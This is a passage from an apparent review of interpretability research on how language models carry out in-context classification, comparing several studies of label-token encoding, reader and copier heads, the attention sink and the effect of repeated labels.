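Gao and Gao used labels of this kind to test whether a label token stores the class of the sentence in its keys and the identity of the label in its values. They changed either the class or the label, then copied either keys or values from the changed prompt into the original. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using prompts with an arrow in place of the colon.

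They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer. The margin fell by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. They then copied only some of the keys and values at the label positions. In Qwen, the values in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. Each layer of Qwen has eight sets of keys and values, and four attention heads share each set. Three of the 72 sets in these nine layers accounted for about half of the total effect, and a single set in layer 24 accounted for a quarter.

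In the second experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels but replaced the sentence in a demonstration with a sentence from the other class, so that "foo" followed a complaint instead of a compliment. Qwen's margin fell by 2.87 nats. The table shows how much of each change passed through the label tokens' keys and values at eight heads that attend sharply to matching labels.

| Change to the prompt (Qwen3-4B) | Whole effect, nats | Through the keys of eight heads | Through their values |
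|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Sentence of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Changing the labels has an effect through the label tokens' values, which their keys slightly counteract. The effect of changing the sentence comes almost entirely through the keys. A label token therefore works something like an entry in a lookup table, where a later head matches on the class of the sentence and retrieves the label.

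The evidence is less complete for the keys than for the values. The eight heads account for only about a fifth of the effect of the changed sentence. Gao and Gao also report an effect of −2.35 nats for all label tokens in layers 21 to 29, which would be most of the total effect. But they attribute this result to the keys in one place and to the keys and values together in another. If it covers both, only the result for the eight heads cleanly separates the keys from the values. The whole effect was also much smaller in the other models, at −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama.

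A changed sentence differs from the original in more than its class, so Gao and Gao checked whether the other differences were responsible by substituting another sentence of the same class and length. The margin changed by +0.08 nats (95% interval −0.07 to +0.23), and copying internal vectors from this prompt never moved it by more than 0.06. A label token may well store other details of its sentence, such as whether the complaint was about soup or service, but only the class affected the answer in these tasks.

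### The heads that write the class

In Qwen, Gao and Gao found about twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36, counting from zero. At the label token, each of these heads attends to the words of the preceding sentence and adds information about that sentence's class to the label token's residual stream.

No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. The top twenty together account for 64–92% of it, but removing six of the heads identified as writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the group than for any one head, and a list of the heads would be little help in predicting what the model would do without one of them.

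For each task, these heads write along a single direction $u$ in the residual stream. The direction is the same for both labels, and the sign of what the heads write indicates the class. A complaint pushes the label token one way along $u$, and a compliment pushes it the other way. The sign was consistent in 95% to 100% of the examples that Gao and Gao had not used to find the direction. One direction is enough because these tasks have only two classes. A task with six question types would need more, and the account doesn't extend to tasks with many classes.

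The effect of writing to the label tokens also depends on how it is spread across layers. Gao and Gao added $u$ to the label tokens of SmolLM3 by hand, using classification tasks that the model could not do on its own, and also supplied the class of the query text. Adding $u$ in layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the amount, the single addition raised the margin by only 0.20 nats and the divided one by 0.69. They suggest that each layer processes what the previous one has written, and that a large addition in one layer misses some of this processing.

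These writer heads don't fully match the route through the colon, because they attend to the sentence's words and not to the arrow. But the two studies selected heads differently. Cho and colleagues counted a head only if it gave enough attention to the forerunner token, which would exclude a head that spread its attention over the sentence. Gao and Gao ranked heads by their contribution to the class at the label, which could favour such heads. In a trace of one prompt in Qwen, the heads wrote more into the labels and arrows than into the sentence words at every layer. Both routes probably exist, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in the same model.

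### Classes that the model does not write

Models never write some classification rules into the label tokens, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Gao and Gao tested classes based on the parity of a word, its third letter, and rules about digits, and the models did not learn to apply them. A linear classifier could not recover the class from the vector at the arrow in any layer for any of these rules. By contrast, it could recover topic and sentiment there by layer 13, and the language of the sentence by layer 8.

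This suggests that writer heads can only pass on a distinction the model has already computed. To test whether the rest of the mechanism would work with the missing information supplied, Gao and Gao manually added a class direction in parity prompts, both to the label tokens with the same class as the query text and to the query position. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding the direction in only one of these places had almost no effect, and adding it to the wrong label tokens hurt performance.

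The result shows that later heads can use a class they did not have to compute. The test was lenient, though, because the researchers provided the class of the query text as well as that of the demonstrations, so the model only had to match the two and copy a label. The link between linear recoverability and learning is also a correlation over a small number of tasks, as Gao and Gao acknowledge. Still, the findings fit the order Cho and colleagues found in Llama 3 70B, which first forms a representation of the review and then copies it.

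### Shallow layers or middle layers

The three studies give quite different answers to the question of where the writing happens.

| Study | Model | Layers | Share of depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT2-XL | first 5 of 48 | up to 10% | Isolation changes the predictions |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | roughly 28 to 35 of 80 | 35% to 45% | Label tokens become similar to colons |
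| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B | 10 to 23 of 36 | 28% to 67% | Heads write the class at the label |

In the newer studies, most of the writing happens around the middle of the model or slightly before it. But the order of the steps (encoding, copying and reading) is clear only in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller Llama and Falcon models, Cho and colleagues found that the steps overlapped too much to separate by layer.

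Gao and Gao's results for Llama-3.2-3B show that the model uses the class in the middle layers, but it could have written the class into the label tokens earlier. When a sentence changed, copying the keys and values of the label tokens in layers 7 to 13 or 14 to 20 had an effect of −0.15 nats each, compared with −0.02 for layers 0 to 6 and −0.04 for layers 21 to 27. Gao and Gao conclude that the early layers had not yet written the class. But copying keys and values in a layer changes only what other tokens read from the label in that layer. If layer 3 wrote the class and no head read it until layer 12, copying the keys and values of layers 0 to 6 would have no effect. The writer heads in Qwen are better evidence of the depth at which the class is written.

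The difference between the models may explain part of the disagreement. GPT2-XL is much older and weaker than Qwen3-4B, and may rely more on individual words available near the input. But Wang and colleagues got a similar result with LLaMA-33B, which could do the task well. I think a more likely explanation is that isolation in the first five layers damages something other than the opinion in the review.

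Cho and colleagues suggest that the model uses line breaks and colons to keep track of where each demonstration begins and ends. In the prompt they examined, most heads in layer 2 of Llama 3 70B attended to these markers. When they removed the line breaks, the colons and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" from film-review prompts, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 51.0%, which is about chance. Replacing the colons with "@" made hardly any difference, so the model apparently needs regular markers but doesn't rely on particular symbols.

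A label token that can't attend to anything in the first five layers can't pick up these markers there. It may then enter the middle layers as an ordinary word, without any sign that it is an answer in a list of examples. This would fit the news article for which isolation left "World" as the most probable label but made a line break and "The" the most probable next tokens. The model no longer seemed to be predicting a label. Wang and colleagues saw a similar tendency to predict common words such as "the" in a separate experiment, when they left out the vectors of the formatting words. The article is a single example chosen to illustrate word loyalty, so it doesn't show how often isolation has this effect.

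Isolation also removes attention that is unrelated to content or format. Suppose a head at "Positive" places 60% of its attention on the first token of the prompt, 30% on the review and 10% on "Positive" itself. If isolation sets the first two weights to zero and the third is not rescaled, the head's weights add up to 10% instead of 100%. Later layers would then receive a vector unlike any produced in training. Isolating random words causes the same kind of disturbance, but the answer may depend less on those words.

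Both accounts could be partly right. In the early layers, label tokens could collect individual words such as "superb" or "dull", and the middle layers could add the opinion of the sentence as a whole. Early isolation would then remove useful information about the review without removing the summary. Gao and Gao built a small transformer by hand in which the first layer's heads write the class into the label tokens, which works because the class is already available to them. Attention can therefore write the class early, but whether it does depends on how much processing the model needs before it can tell the classes apart, which we expect to differ between a review full of praise and a sarcastic one.

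Isolating the label tokens of GPT2-XL in one band of layers at a time, including the middle layers, would help separate these explanations. The label tokens should still be able to attend to the first token and the formatting, so that the intervention blocks only their attention to the words of the reviews. If the effect remained in the first five layers, those layers would be supplying content, as Wang and colleagues proposed. If it moved to the middle layers, the original result would mostly reflect the loss of the format. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3-4B would show whether the two models differ or only the methods used to study them.

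## How the last position finds and copies a label

Once each label token holds the class of the text before it, the model still has to select one of the labels. In the film-review prompt, the last colon follows "The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense", and the answer should be "Negative". In most accounts of this step, attention heads first bring the class of the third review into the vector at the last colon. Heads in higher layers then compute a query vector from that vector, compare the query with the keys at "Positive" and "Negative", and copy more of the value from the better match. Finally, the remaining layers use the copied label to raise the probability of "Negative".

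Wang and colleagues found, using AUC-ROC, that attention to a label token in deep layers predicts the answer. The result fits this outline but doesn't explain why a head attends to one label token more than another.

### A learned measure of similarity

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed that heads compare the query text with the demonstrations. If $h$ is the residual stream at the last colon and $r_i$ the residual stream at label token $i$, a head's score for that token is

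$$s_i = \frac{(W_Q h)\cdot(W_K r_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and key vectors. Yu and Ananiadou liken the two matrices to two towers, a design from search systems in which one network encodes the request, another encodes each item, and the dot product measures how well they match. The matrices determine what counts as similar. They acquired this measure in pretraining, and the prompt only supplies the vectors to compare.

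The idea came from a small test on GPT2-large. The prompt labeled "love" and "like" as "bar" and "eight" and "two" as "foo", then ended with "one". Yu and Ananiadou looked up the words closest to the vectors of a head in layer 22. At the first "bar", the value vector was close to "BAR" and "Barron", and the key vector to "love", "kisses" and "charms". At the last "foo", the value vector was close to "foo", and the key vector to words including "three", "twelve" and "sixteen". So the keys reflected the demonstrations and the values reflected the labels, the same division that Gao and Gao later found by patching.

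For the main experiment they used Llama-7B and GPT-J on five datasets, with two demonstrations per class and the labels "foo" and "bar". They ranked heads in the deep layers by how much accuracy fell when they set a head's parameters to zero, and separately by how much the head's output directly raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, twelve heads were in the top ten on both rankings for one of the labels, six for "foo" and six for "bar".

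| Model | Correct label | Accuracy, all heads intact | Without the six "foo" heads | Without the six "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou summarize this as a fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, but that average covers only the cases where they removed the heads supporting the correct label. Removing the other six heads raised accuracy to about 99%. Without its "foo" heads, Llama answers "bar" to nearly everything, which would also happen if those heads made "foo" more likely in every prompt without comparing anything. Setting a head's parameters to zero removes any such constant effect, whereas replacing its output with an average, as Gao and Gao do, would preserve it.

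The attention scores are better evidence of a comparison. In Llama's "foo" heads, the values at both kinds of label token supported their own label about equally, but when "foo" was correct, these heads gave 74% of their attention to the "foo" tokens and 5% to the "bar" tokens. When Yu and Ananiadou exchanged the labels so that "bar" became correct, attention to "foo" in the "foo" heads fell by 22% in Llama and 43% in GPT-J, while attention to "bar" in the "bar" heads rose by 91% and 86%, respectively. The values did not shift toward the new answer, so attention is the more likely cause of the switch.

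But a 22% fall from 74% still leaves about 58%, so Llama's "foo" heads gave most of their attention to "foo" even when the answer was "bar". They seem to favor one label by default, and any comparison with the query text only adjusts that bias.

The prompts also had a design flaw. The two demonstrations with the correct label always came last, so a model could score 100% by repeating the most recent label. Exchanging the labels moved the "foo" tokens from the end of the list to the beginning, and attention to them could have fallen because they were further from the last position. Yu and Ananiadou's reordering tests show that position affects these heads. A cleaner test of similarity would change only the query text.

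### Induction heads and correct induction heads

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues measured how many heads attend to the correct labels. They count a head as an induction head if its attention from the target position to all label tokens adds up to at least $5k/n$, where $k$ is the number of demonstrations and $n$ the number of tokens. This is five times what the label tokens would receive if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the same multiple used for forerunner token heads. A head is a correct induction head if its attention to label tokens of the correct class adds up to at least $5k/(n|\mathbb{Y}|)$, where $|\mathbb{Y}|$ is the number of classes.

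In a 200-token film-review prompt with four demonstrations, the threshold is 0.10 for total attention to the label tokens and 0.05 for attention to the correct label's tokens. If the answer is "Negative", a head that gives 0.09 of its attention to the "Negative" tokens and 0.03 to the "Positive" ones passes both thresholds. A head that gives 0.02 to "Negative" and 0.10 to "Positive" passes only the first, so it is an induction head but not a correct one.

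In Llama 3 70B, both kinds were most common somewhat above the layers where content moves from the colons to the label tokens, and layer 31 of 80 had the most correct heads. More than half of the induction heads were not correct. Cho and colleagues conclude that most heads copy labels almost at random and only a minority find the demonstrations that resemble the query text.

The way demonstrations were sampled probably explains part of this. Each prompt had four randomly chosen demonstrations, and one of the datasets has six classes. If all six were equally common, the correct label would be missing from about 48% of the prompts, and no head can be correct on those. The second threshold, however, is lenient, because a head that gives 0.05 to each of the two labels counts as correct even though it has no preference between them.

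To measure preference directly, Cho and colleagues computed the share of a head's label attention that went to the correct label. This share was low when averaged over all heads in a layer, and also when they compared the full residual streams without any head's matrices. The best head in each layer did much better, but they chose it separately for every prompt by checking which head had favoured the correct label, and with 64 heads in a layer, some head will often do so by luck.

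We should still expect matching to work in some heads and fail in others, because the residual stream at a label token contains much more than the class of the review. Suppose we describe each review by two numbers, −1 or +1 for its opinion and −2 or +2 for its genre. The query text is a complaint about a comedy, $(-1, +2)$. The "Positive" demonstration praises a comedy, $(+1, +2)$, and the "Negative" one complains about a thriller, $(-1, -2)$. The dot product with the query text is $-1+4=3$ for "Positive" and $1-4=-3$ for "Negative", so comparing the full vectors picks the wrong label because the query and the "Positive" demonstration share a genre. A head whose matrices keep only the first number gets −1 for "Positive" and +1 for "Negative", so it picks the right label.

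Each head compares vectors in its own subspace, meaning the limited set of directions that its query and key matrices preserve. A subspace that suits film reviews may not suit questions. Cho and colleagues tested this by checking whether the same heads were correct on different datasets. With $n_D(h)$ for the number of times head $h$ was correct on dataset $D$, the overlap is

$$S(D_1, D_2) = \frac{2\sum_h \min[n_{D_1}(h),\, n_{D_2}(h)]}{\sum_h [\,n_{D_1}(h) + n_{D_2}(h)\,]}.$$

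Suppose one head is correct 100 times on reviews and 60 times on questions, and another is correct 0 times on reviews and 40 times on questions. The overlap between the two tasks is then $2 \times 60/200 = 0.6$. The measured overlap was substantial but incomplete, because some heads match labels across tasks and others only for particular tasks. This overlap is stronger evidence than the best-head curve, because the same heads would not stand out on several datasets by luck alone.

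High total attention to label tokens is therefore a poor sign that a head matches by class. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selects its induction heads by this total, summing each head's attention from the last colon to all eight label tokens over 50 queries and keeping the top 3%. Based on Cho and colleagues' count, this selection could include many heads that attend no more to the correct label than to the others.

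Attention heads copy labels from the prompt even when none of them is correct, which lowers accuracy. On prompts that lacked the correct label, Llama 3 8B answered correctly 33.4% of the time. When Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the target position to the label tokens in every layer, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. The same intervention raised Falcon 7B's accuracy by 29 points, from 27.4%.

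The model may not copy a label when no demonstration matches the query. In one prompt, the demonstrations paired famous people with their occupations but included no athlete, and the query was "Michael Jordan". The heads in layer 31 of Llama 3 70B attended mostly to the first token, the attention sink, and little to the labels. The model still answered "Athlete" with a probability of 1.00, compared with 0.89 without demonstrations. It can't have copied that word from the prompt, so the demonstrations must have helped in some other way.

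### Why more demonstrations help less and less

Accuracy usually levels off as a prompt gets longer, and Cho and colleagues explain this by the way label tokens fill a head's subspace. They took one film-review prompt and the best matching head in layer 31 of Llama 3 70B, and mapped where a query vector would have to lie for the head to favour each label. For a query at $q$, the preference for "Positive" is

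$$A(q) = \sum_{i \in \text{positive}} q^\top W_Q^\top W_K r_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{negative}} q^\top W_Q^\top W_K r_i .$$

Adding a second demonstration changed the map a lot, but adding a sixteenth hardly changed it. Cho and colleagues reason that because the demonstrations come from the same distribution, the vector of a new one usually falls in a region that earlier vectors already cover.

In the formula, the demonstrations affect $A(q)$ only through the difference between two sums. A second demonstration supplies half of the terms and can turn the boundary between the labels by a large angle. A sixteenth demonstration supplies one term in sixteen, so it usually shifts the boundary less, though an unusual review could still shift it substantially.

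The evidence is a set of maps for one prompt and four further samples, using heads that Cho and colleagues had picked because they matched well. They did not test whether accuracy stops rising where the maps stop changing. They also attribute part of the benefit of demonstrations to better encoding of the query text at the colon, which could level off for other reasons.

### How the class of the query text reaches the last position

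Gao and Gao ran the cleaner test of similarity that was still missing for the "foo" and "bar" heads. They kept every demonstration in place and replaced only the query text with text from the other class. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, so agreement with other groups' results matters more than usual.

In Qwen3-4B, changing the query text moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Patching the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 at the last position reproduced −1.10 of this. Patching only two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, reproduced −0.53, or 40% of the whole effect, while random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05. The two heads write a representation of the query text's class at the last position, which Gao and Gao call the query code.

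This code is almost perpendicular to the direction of the class information in the label tokens, with a cosine of 0.07 between them. A head can still match the two because it applies $W_Q$ to one and $W_K$ to the other, and the results can line up even if the original directions don't. This fits the two-tower description well, since the towers also encode their inputs separately.

Gao and Gao tested which heads use the code by patching in the output of the two heads while keeping the query vectors of later heads at their original values. Fixing the queries in layers 24 to 29 reduced the patch's effect from −0.53 to −0.14 nats, and fixing them in layers 24 to 35 reduced it to −0.04. The code therefore acts almost entirely by changing the queries of later heads.

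All three models have a query code, but only Qwen has a prominent pair of heads that writes 40% of it. In SmolLM3, more heads share in writing the code, and in Llama 3.2 the writing extends over layers 10 to 27 of 28.

### Reader heads and why one is not enough

The heads that use this code are the reader heads, which Gao and Gao define as heads whose attention from the last position favours label tokens of the matching class. They count about ninety in Qwen's upper layers. They picked twenty using one set of prompts and removed them on a fresh set, which reduced the margin by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95). Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02. They report a normal margin of 0.68 nats for prompts with twelve demonstrations, so the loss is about as large as the model's whole preference for the correct label.

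Removing any one reader worsened performance by at most 0.09 nats. In Llama 3.2, removing twenty readers together worsened it by 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations, but with six demonstrations the effect was too small to detect.

Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers by a limit on output. If a head gives attention $m_i$ to label tokens whose values differ by $\Delta v$ between the labels, its direct contribution to the margin is at most

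$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho},$$

where $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ is the matrix that turns values into the head's output, $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours one label over the other, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final residual stream. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 0.68 nats then needs at least four heads, and one of 1.3 nats needs seven. The actual computation is much more spread out. When the class flips, fourteen heads account for half of the direct change and 46 for 80%.

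This arithmetic holds only for direct contributions, so it doesn't rule out a single indispensable reader. A reader can also act indirectly, by writing a label into the residual stream for many later heads to read. The single-head removals are better evidence because they include these indirect effects, and they revealed no such reader.

Limited output is also not the whole reason. If it were, amplifying a few readers should compensate for removing the rest. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four. This reduced the loss from 0.89 to 0.46 nats with rare words as labels, but only from 0.50 to 0.44 with labels such as "foo" and "bar". They conclude that the removed heads carry information that the three lack, but do not determine why training divided the work among the heads this way.

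A reader's weak preference may be part of the answer. Readers typically score a matching label token 0.2 to 0.4 nats above the others, giving it 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention. Their scores also vary by about 0.5 nats between label tokens for other reasons. In a short prompt, one reader could easily favour the wrong label, but a large group of readers would be wrong less often if their errors differed.

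Larger models seem to rely even less on any one head. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the strongest reader's effect fell from 22% to 15% of the margin. *In-Context Fixation* (2026), which examines how demonstrations labelled "cat" affect answers about descriptions of dogs, also found heads that are sufficient but not necessary to promote a label, and infers a distributed circuit. But those heads promote labels in general, so the result supports the idea that many heads share the work, but not the idea that they match by class.

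Several factors may explain why Yu and Ananiadou could change nearly every answer by removing six heads. They measured accuracy, which can collapse after a small change if the margins are small. They also removed heads that favoured one particular label, whereas a reader in Gao and Gao's sense copies whichever label matches. The older models may also rely on fewer heads, but no experiment has applied both methods to the same model.

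### From the copied label to the answer

Most of the final answer comes from late attention heads, which Gao and Gao call copier heads, rather than from the readers. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could split the margin into contributions from each part of the model. Qwen's margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29, where most readers are, contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11.

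This split attributes the result to whichever component wrote last, so it can't show where a copier's information came from. To trace the source, Gao and Gao compared prompts with versions in which a class had changed, and patched the outputs of twenty readers from one into the other. They then repeated the patch while holding the inputs of later components at their original values. The table gives the results for prompts that use rare words as labels.

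| | Share of the change that passes through twenty readers | Of this, through late attention | Through late MLPs | Directly to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| SmolLM3-3B | about 100% | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | none | none | all |

Copier heads are therefore only one of three routes that carry the readers' output in Qwen and SmolLM3. In Llama, keeping the late inputs fixed did not reduce the effect at all, so its readers apparently write the answer without using later layers. The outline therefore needs a separate final step for only some models.

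### A formula for attention to matching labels

A head's attention adds up to one, so the share that goes to matching labels depends on everything else that competes for it. Gao and Gao turn this into a formula. Suppose a prompt has $N$ label tokens, of which $n_m$ match the class of the query text. A head that scores matching tokens $L$ nats above the other label tokens gives each of them $a = e^L$ times as much attention. The attention sink and the remaining words together get as much attention as $c$ non-matching label tokens. The attention on matching label tokens is then

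$$m = \frac{a\,n_m}{a\,n_m + (N - n_m) + c} .$$

For example, take the invented constants $a = 4$ and $c = 10$. With twelve demonstrations in two classes, six labels match, and $m = 24/(24+6+10) = 0.60$. With twelve demonstrations in six classes, only two match, and $m = 8/(8+10+10) = 0.29$. With one demonstration for each of two classes, $m = 4/(4+1+10) = 0.27$. The head gives a matching token the same relative weight in all three prompts, but $m$ differs because the numbers of matching and non-matching labels differ.

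The algebra holds for any softmax, so the empirical claim is that a head's $a$ and $c$ stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao write the sink and the remaining words as separate terms, but the measurements determine only their sum. The sink's score also depends on whether any label in the prompt repeats.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations in two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the fit had two free constants for only four kinds of prompt. Some heads also gave only a few hundredths of their attention to matching labels, so predicting zero for them would also have come within 0.1.

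Predicting attention in new prompts is a harder test of the formula. With one demonstration per class, the constants from the longer prompts gave a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, and the error was within 0.1 for 69% of heads in Qwen and 83% in Llama. With eighteen demonstrations, the formula failed. Its median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set for success. It predicted too much attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of heads.

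With the invented constants, going from six matching labels to nine should raise $m$ from 0.60 to $36/(36+9+10) = 0.65$. In the real models, the total attention to matching labels hardly grew. One of Qwen's readers in layer 29 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so each label's share fell from about 0.030 to 0.021. The sink's share also stayed nearly constant, at 0.34 to 0.36 in what Gao and Gao call Qwen's sharpest readers. They use the same phrase for heads that give up to 0.8 of their attention to matching labels, but these can't all be the same heads, since the two shares would add up to more than one.

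A longer prompt also has more words in its demonstrations, which the formula does not account for because it keeps $c$ fixed. That could explain some of the error, but not why each head's total stays so constant, which Gao and Gao also leave unexplained. Yu and Ananiadou, and Cho and colleagues, support the general idea that heads match the query text with label tokens, but their papers predate the formula and do not test it.

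The fixed totals may also help explain why accuracy levels off. If the share of attention on matching labels stays the same however many there are, extra demonstrations cannot make the model copy the correct label more strongly. They can only average the copied label over more examples, which helps less once the average is stable.

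## How repetition, order and label counts change the reading of labels

Heads at the last position divide their attention between the label tokens and the sink at the start of the prompt. The split depends partly on whether any label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao found this when they varied the number of demonstrations. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

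Extra demonstrations also add information, which could itself explain the rise. But the model retrieved even labels that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated. To keep the amount of text constant, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in only two labels.

| Sentence | Labels repeat | No label repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The omelet was folded over melted cheese | foo | foo |
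| a wonderful, heartfelt film | bar | bar |
| an absolute joy to read | bar | vex |
| The pancakes were stacked with syrup | foo | baz |
| The steak rested before it was sliced | ? | ? |

Gao and Gao count "foo" as correct in both columns. On prompts like the one on the right, Qwen3-4B produced a label of any kind only 10% of the time.

The examples on the right also conflict, since one sentence about food has the label "foo" and the other has "baz". The effect might come from this conflict rather than from every label being new. These pairs can't rule that out, but some of the heads behind the effect respond to repeated tokens, which favours repetition as the explanation.

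### How a repeated label draws attention away from the sink

In Qwen, the signal starts with the sixteen early heads that link a repeated label to its earlier copies. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then attend evenly to all the label tokens and carry the result to the last position, where it is a single direction in the residual stream that Gao and Gao call $g$. They measured how far the residual stream in layer 23 points along $g$, both with all heads intact and after removing different sets of them.

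| Heads removed | Labels repeat | No label repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.3 | −20.9 | 39.2 |
| Sixteen that detect repeated labels | −0.3 | −19.1 | 18.8 |
| Sixteen with the highest induction scores | +14.0 | −7.4 | 21.4 |
| Sixteen random heads | +17.5 | −21.3 | 38.8 |

Gao and Gao emphasize the prompts with repeated labels, where removing the detectors has by far the largest effect. But the detectors and the induction heads appear about equally important when measured by the difference between the two kinds of prompt, since removing either one cuts that difference roughly in half. Gao and Gao write that they don't know where the other half of the signal comes from, and the induction heads are an obvious candidate. The size of the detectors' effect is also uncertain, because in a later experiment removing them lowered the value on prompts with repeated labels only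 from +18 to +13. Gao and Gao do not explain the discrepancy.

To find out what $g$ does, Gao and Gao added it, at its normal strength in the model, at the last position of prompts without repeated labels. In three reader heads, the sink's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to the score of the matching labels. A random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The gap between matching and non-matching labels widened by only 0.34 to 0.48 nats, so $g$ mostly changes how much attention the labels get as a group.

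For example, suppose a head gives each of two matching labels a weight of 4, each of two other labels a weight of 1, and the sink a weight of 40. Ignoring the other words, the matching labels receive 8/50 of its attention, or 16%. If $g$ divides the sink's weight by ten, they receive 8/14, or 57%. Each matching label still has four times the weight of each other label, but the head now copies much more from the labels.

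Adding $g$ also changes the answer. Gao and Gao first removed the repetition detectors, which by itself raised the margin on prompts without repeats by 0.15 nats. Adding $g$ then brought the margin to 0.58 nats above normal, and adding twice as much brought it to 0.90. One reader in layer 29 reduced its attention to the sink from 0.91 to 0.37. When they removed $g$ from the queries of twenty readers, the gains shrank to 0.43 and 0.61 nats, while removing a random direction from the same queries made no difference. The readers account for part of the effect, but the rest comes through a route that Gao and Gao could not identify.

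The same test worked in other Qwen3 sizes. Adding each model's own $g$ raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.95 at 1.7 billion and 1.11 at 8 billion. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the normal dose raised the margin by only 0.25 nats, with an interval that included zero, but twice the dose raised it by 0.78.

### What a head gets from the sink

Two studies of other models support the idea that heads attend to the sink when no earlier token is relevant to them. One of them, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), found that induction heads attend to the first token in ordinary text. When the text contained a repeated passage, the attention that follows the earlier copy reached 0.84 to 0.93. This is a similar switch, but it depends on literal repetition and doesn't involve labels.

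*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested what happens if a head can't use the sink. Spreading its sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head's output. The paper concludes that a head attending to the sink adds nothing.

That conclusion is too strong for the readers in Qwen. Qwen's tokenizer doesn't put a special token at the start, so the sink is the first word of the prompt. When Gao and Gao set the sink's value vector to zero in the reader layers, the margin fell by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and hardly changed on the others. When they replaced the vector with one from another prompt, the margin fell by 1.50 nats. The sink therefore has some content that affects the answer, particularly when the readers are not attending to labels.

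### Llama's weaker signal and the small trained models

Llama 3.2 produced a label for 67% of the prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Adding $g$ still raised Llama's margin by 0.64 nats and SmolLM3's by 0.53.

The evidence for the earlier step, from repeated labels to $g$, is weaker. Removing the repetition detectors moved $g$ in the expected direction in both models, but the margin, averaged over prompts with and without repeats, rose by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 and fell by 0.39 nats in Llama. Gao and Gao think the detectors also carry other information, and they claim an effect on behaviour only for Qwen. In Llama, the heads with high induction scores keep middle-layer readers attending to the sink, and removing these heads raises the margin by about one nat, so a high induction score does not reliably show that a head helps the model copy labels.

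Models seem to learn during training to withhold a label when a prompt has no repeats. In OLMo-2 1B, which has public intermediate checkpoints, the share of such prompts that still got a label fell from 60–73% at three early checkpoints to 3–17% at three later ones. The model never learned to match labels by class, so withholding a label and choosing the right one are separate skills.

Gao and Gao suggest that holding back is useful because labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent rule. To test this, they trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on artificial sentences with arbitrary labels. When the training prompts always followed a consistent rule, the models answered equally well with and without repeated labels, and no signal like $g$ appeared, as we would expect, since copying a matching label was always correct.

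They then changed the training data so that prompts without repeated labels ended in a random label that none of the demonstrations had used. Four of five models learned the task, and all four developed a repetition signal. Their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats with repeated labels and 1.8 to 2.3 without. Steering along the signal worked in both directions in one model, in one direction in two others, and hardly at all in the fourth. In the first of these models, steering raised the margin without repeated labels from 2.3 to 8.0 nats, while steering along a random direction gave a margin of 1.8.

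The experiment shows that a penalty for needless copying is enough to produce the signal, but Qwen may have learned it for a different reason. In the experiment's training data, repetition was the only clue to whether copying would help, while ordinary text offers many others, such as a heading that announces a list of examples.

### Why later demonstrations count for more

Language models often favour the labels of the last few demonstrations, a tendency called recency bias. If a prompt ends with several "Negative" reviews, the model is more likely to label a lukewarm query "Negative" than if the same reviews had come first. Researchers have attributed this bias to three different parts of the model.

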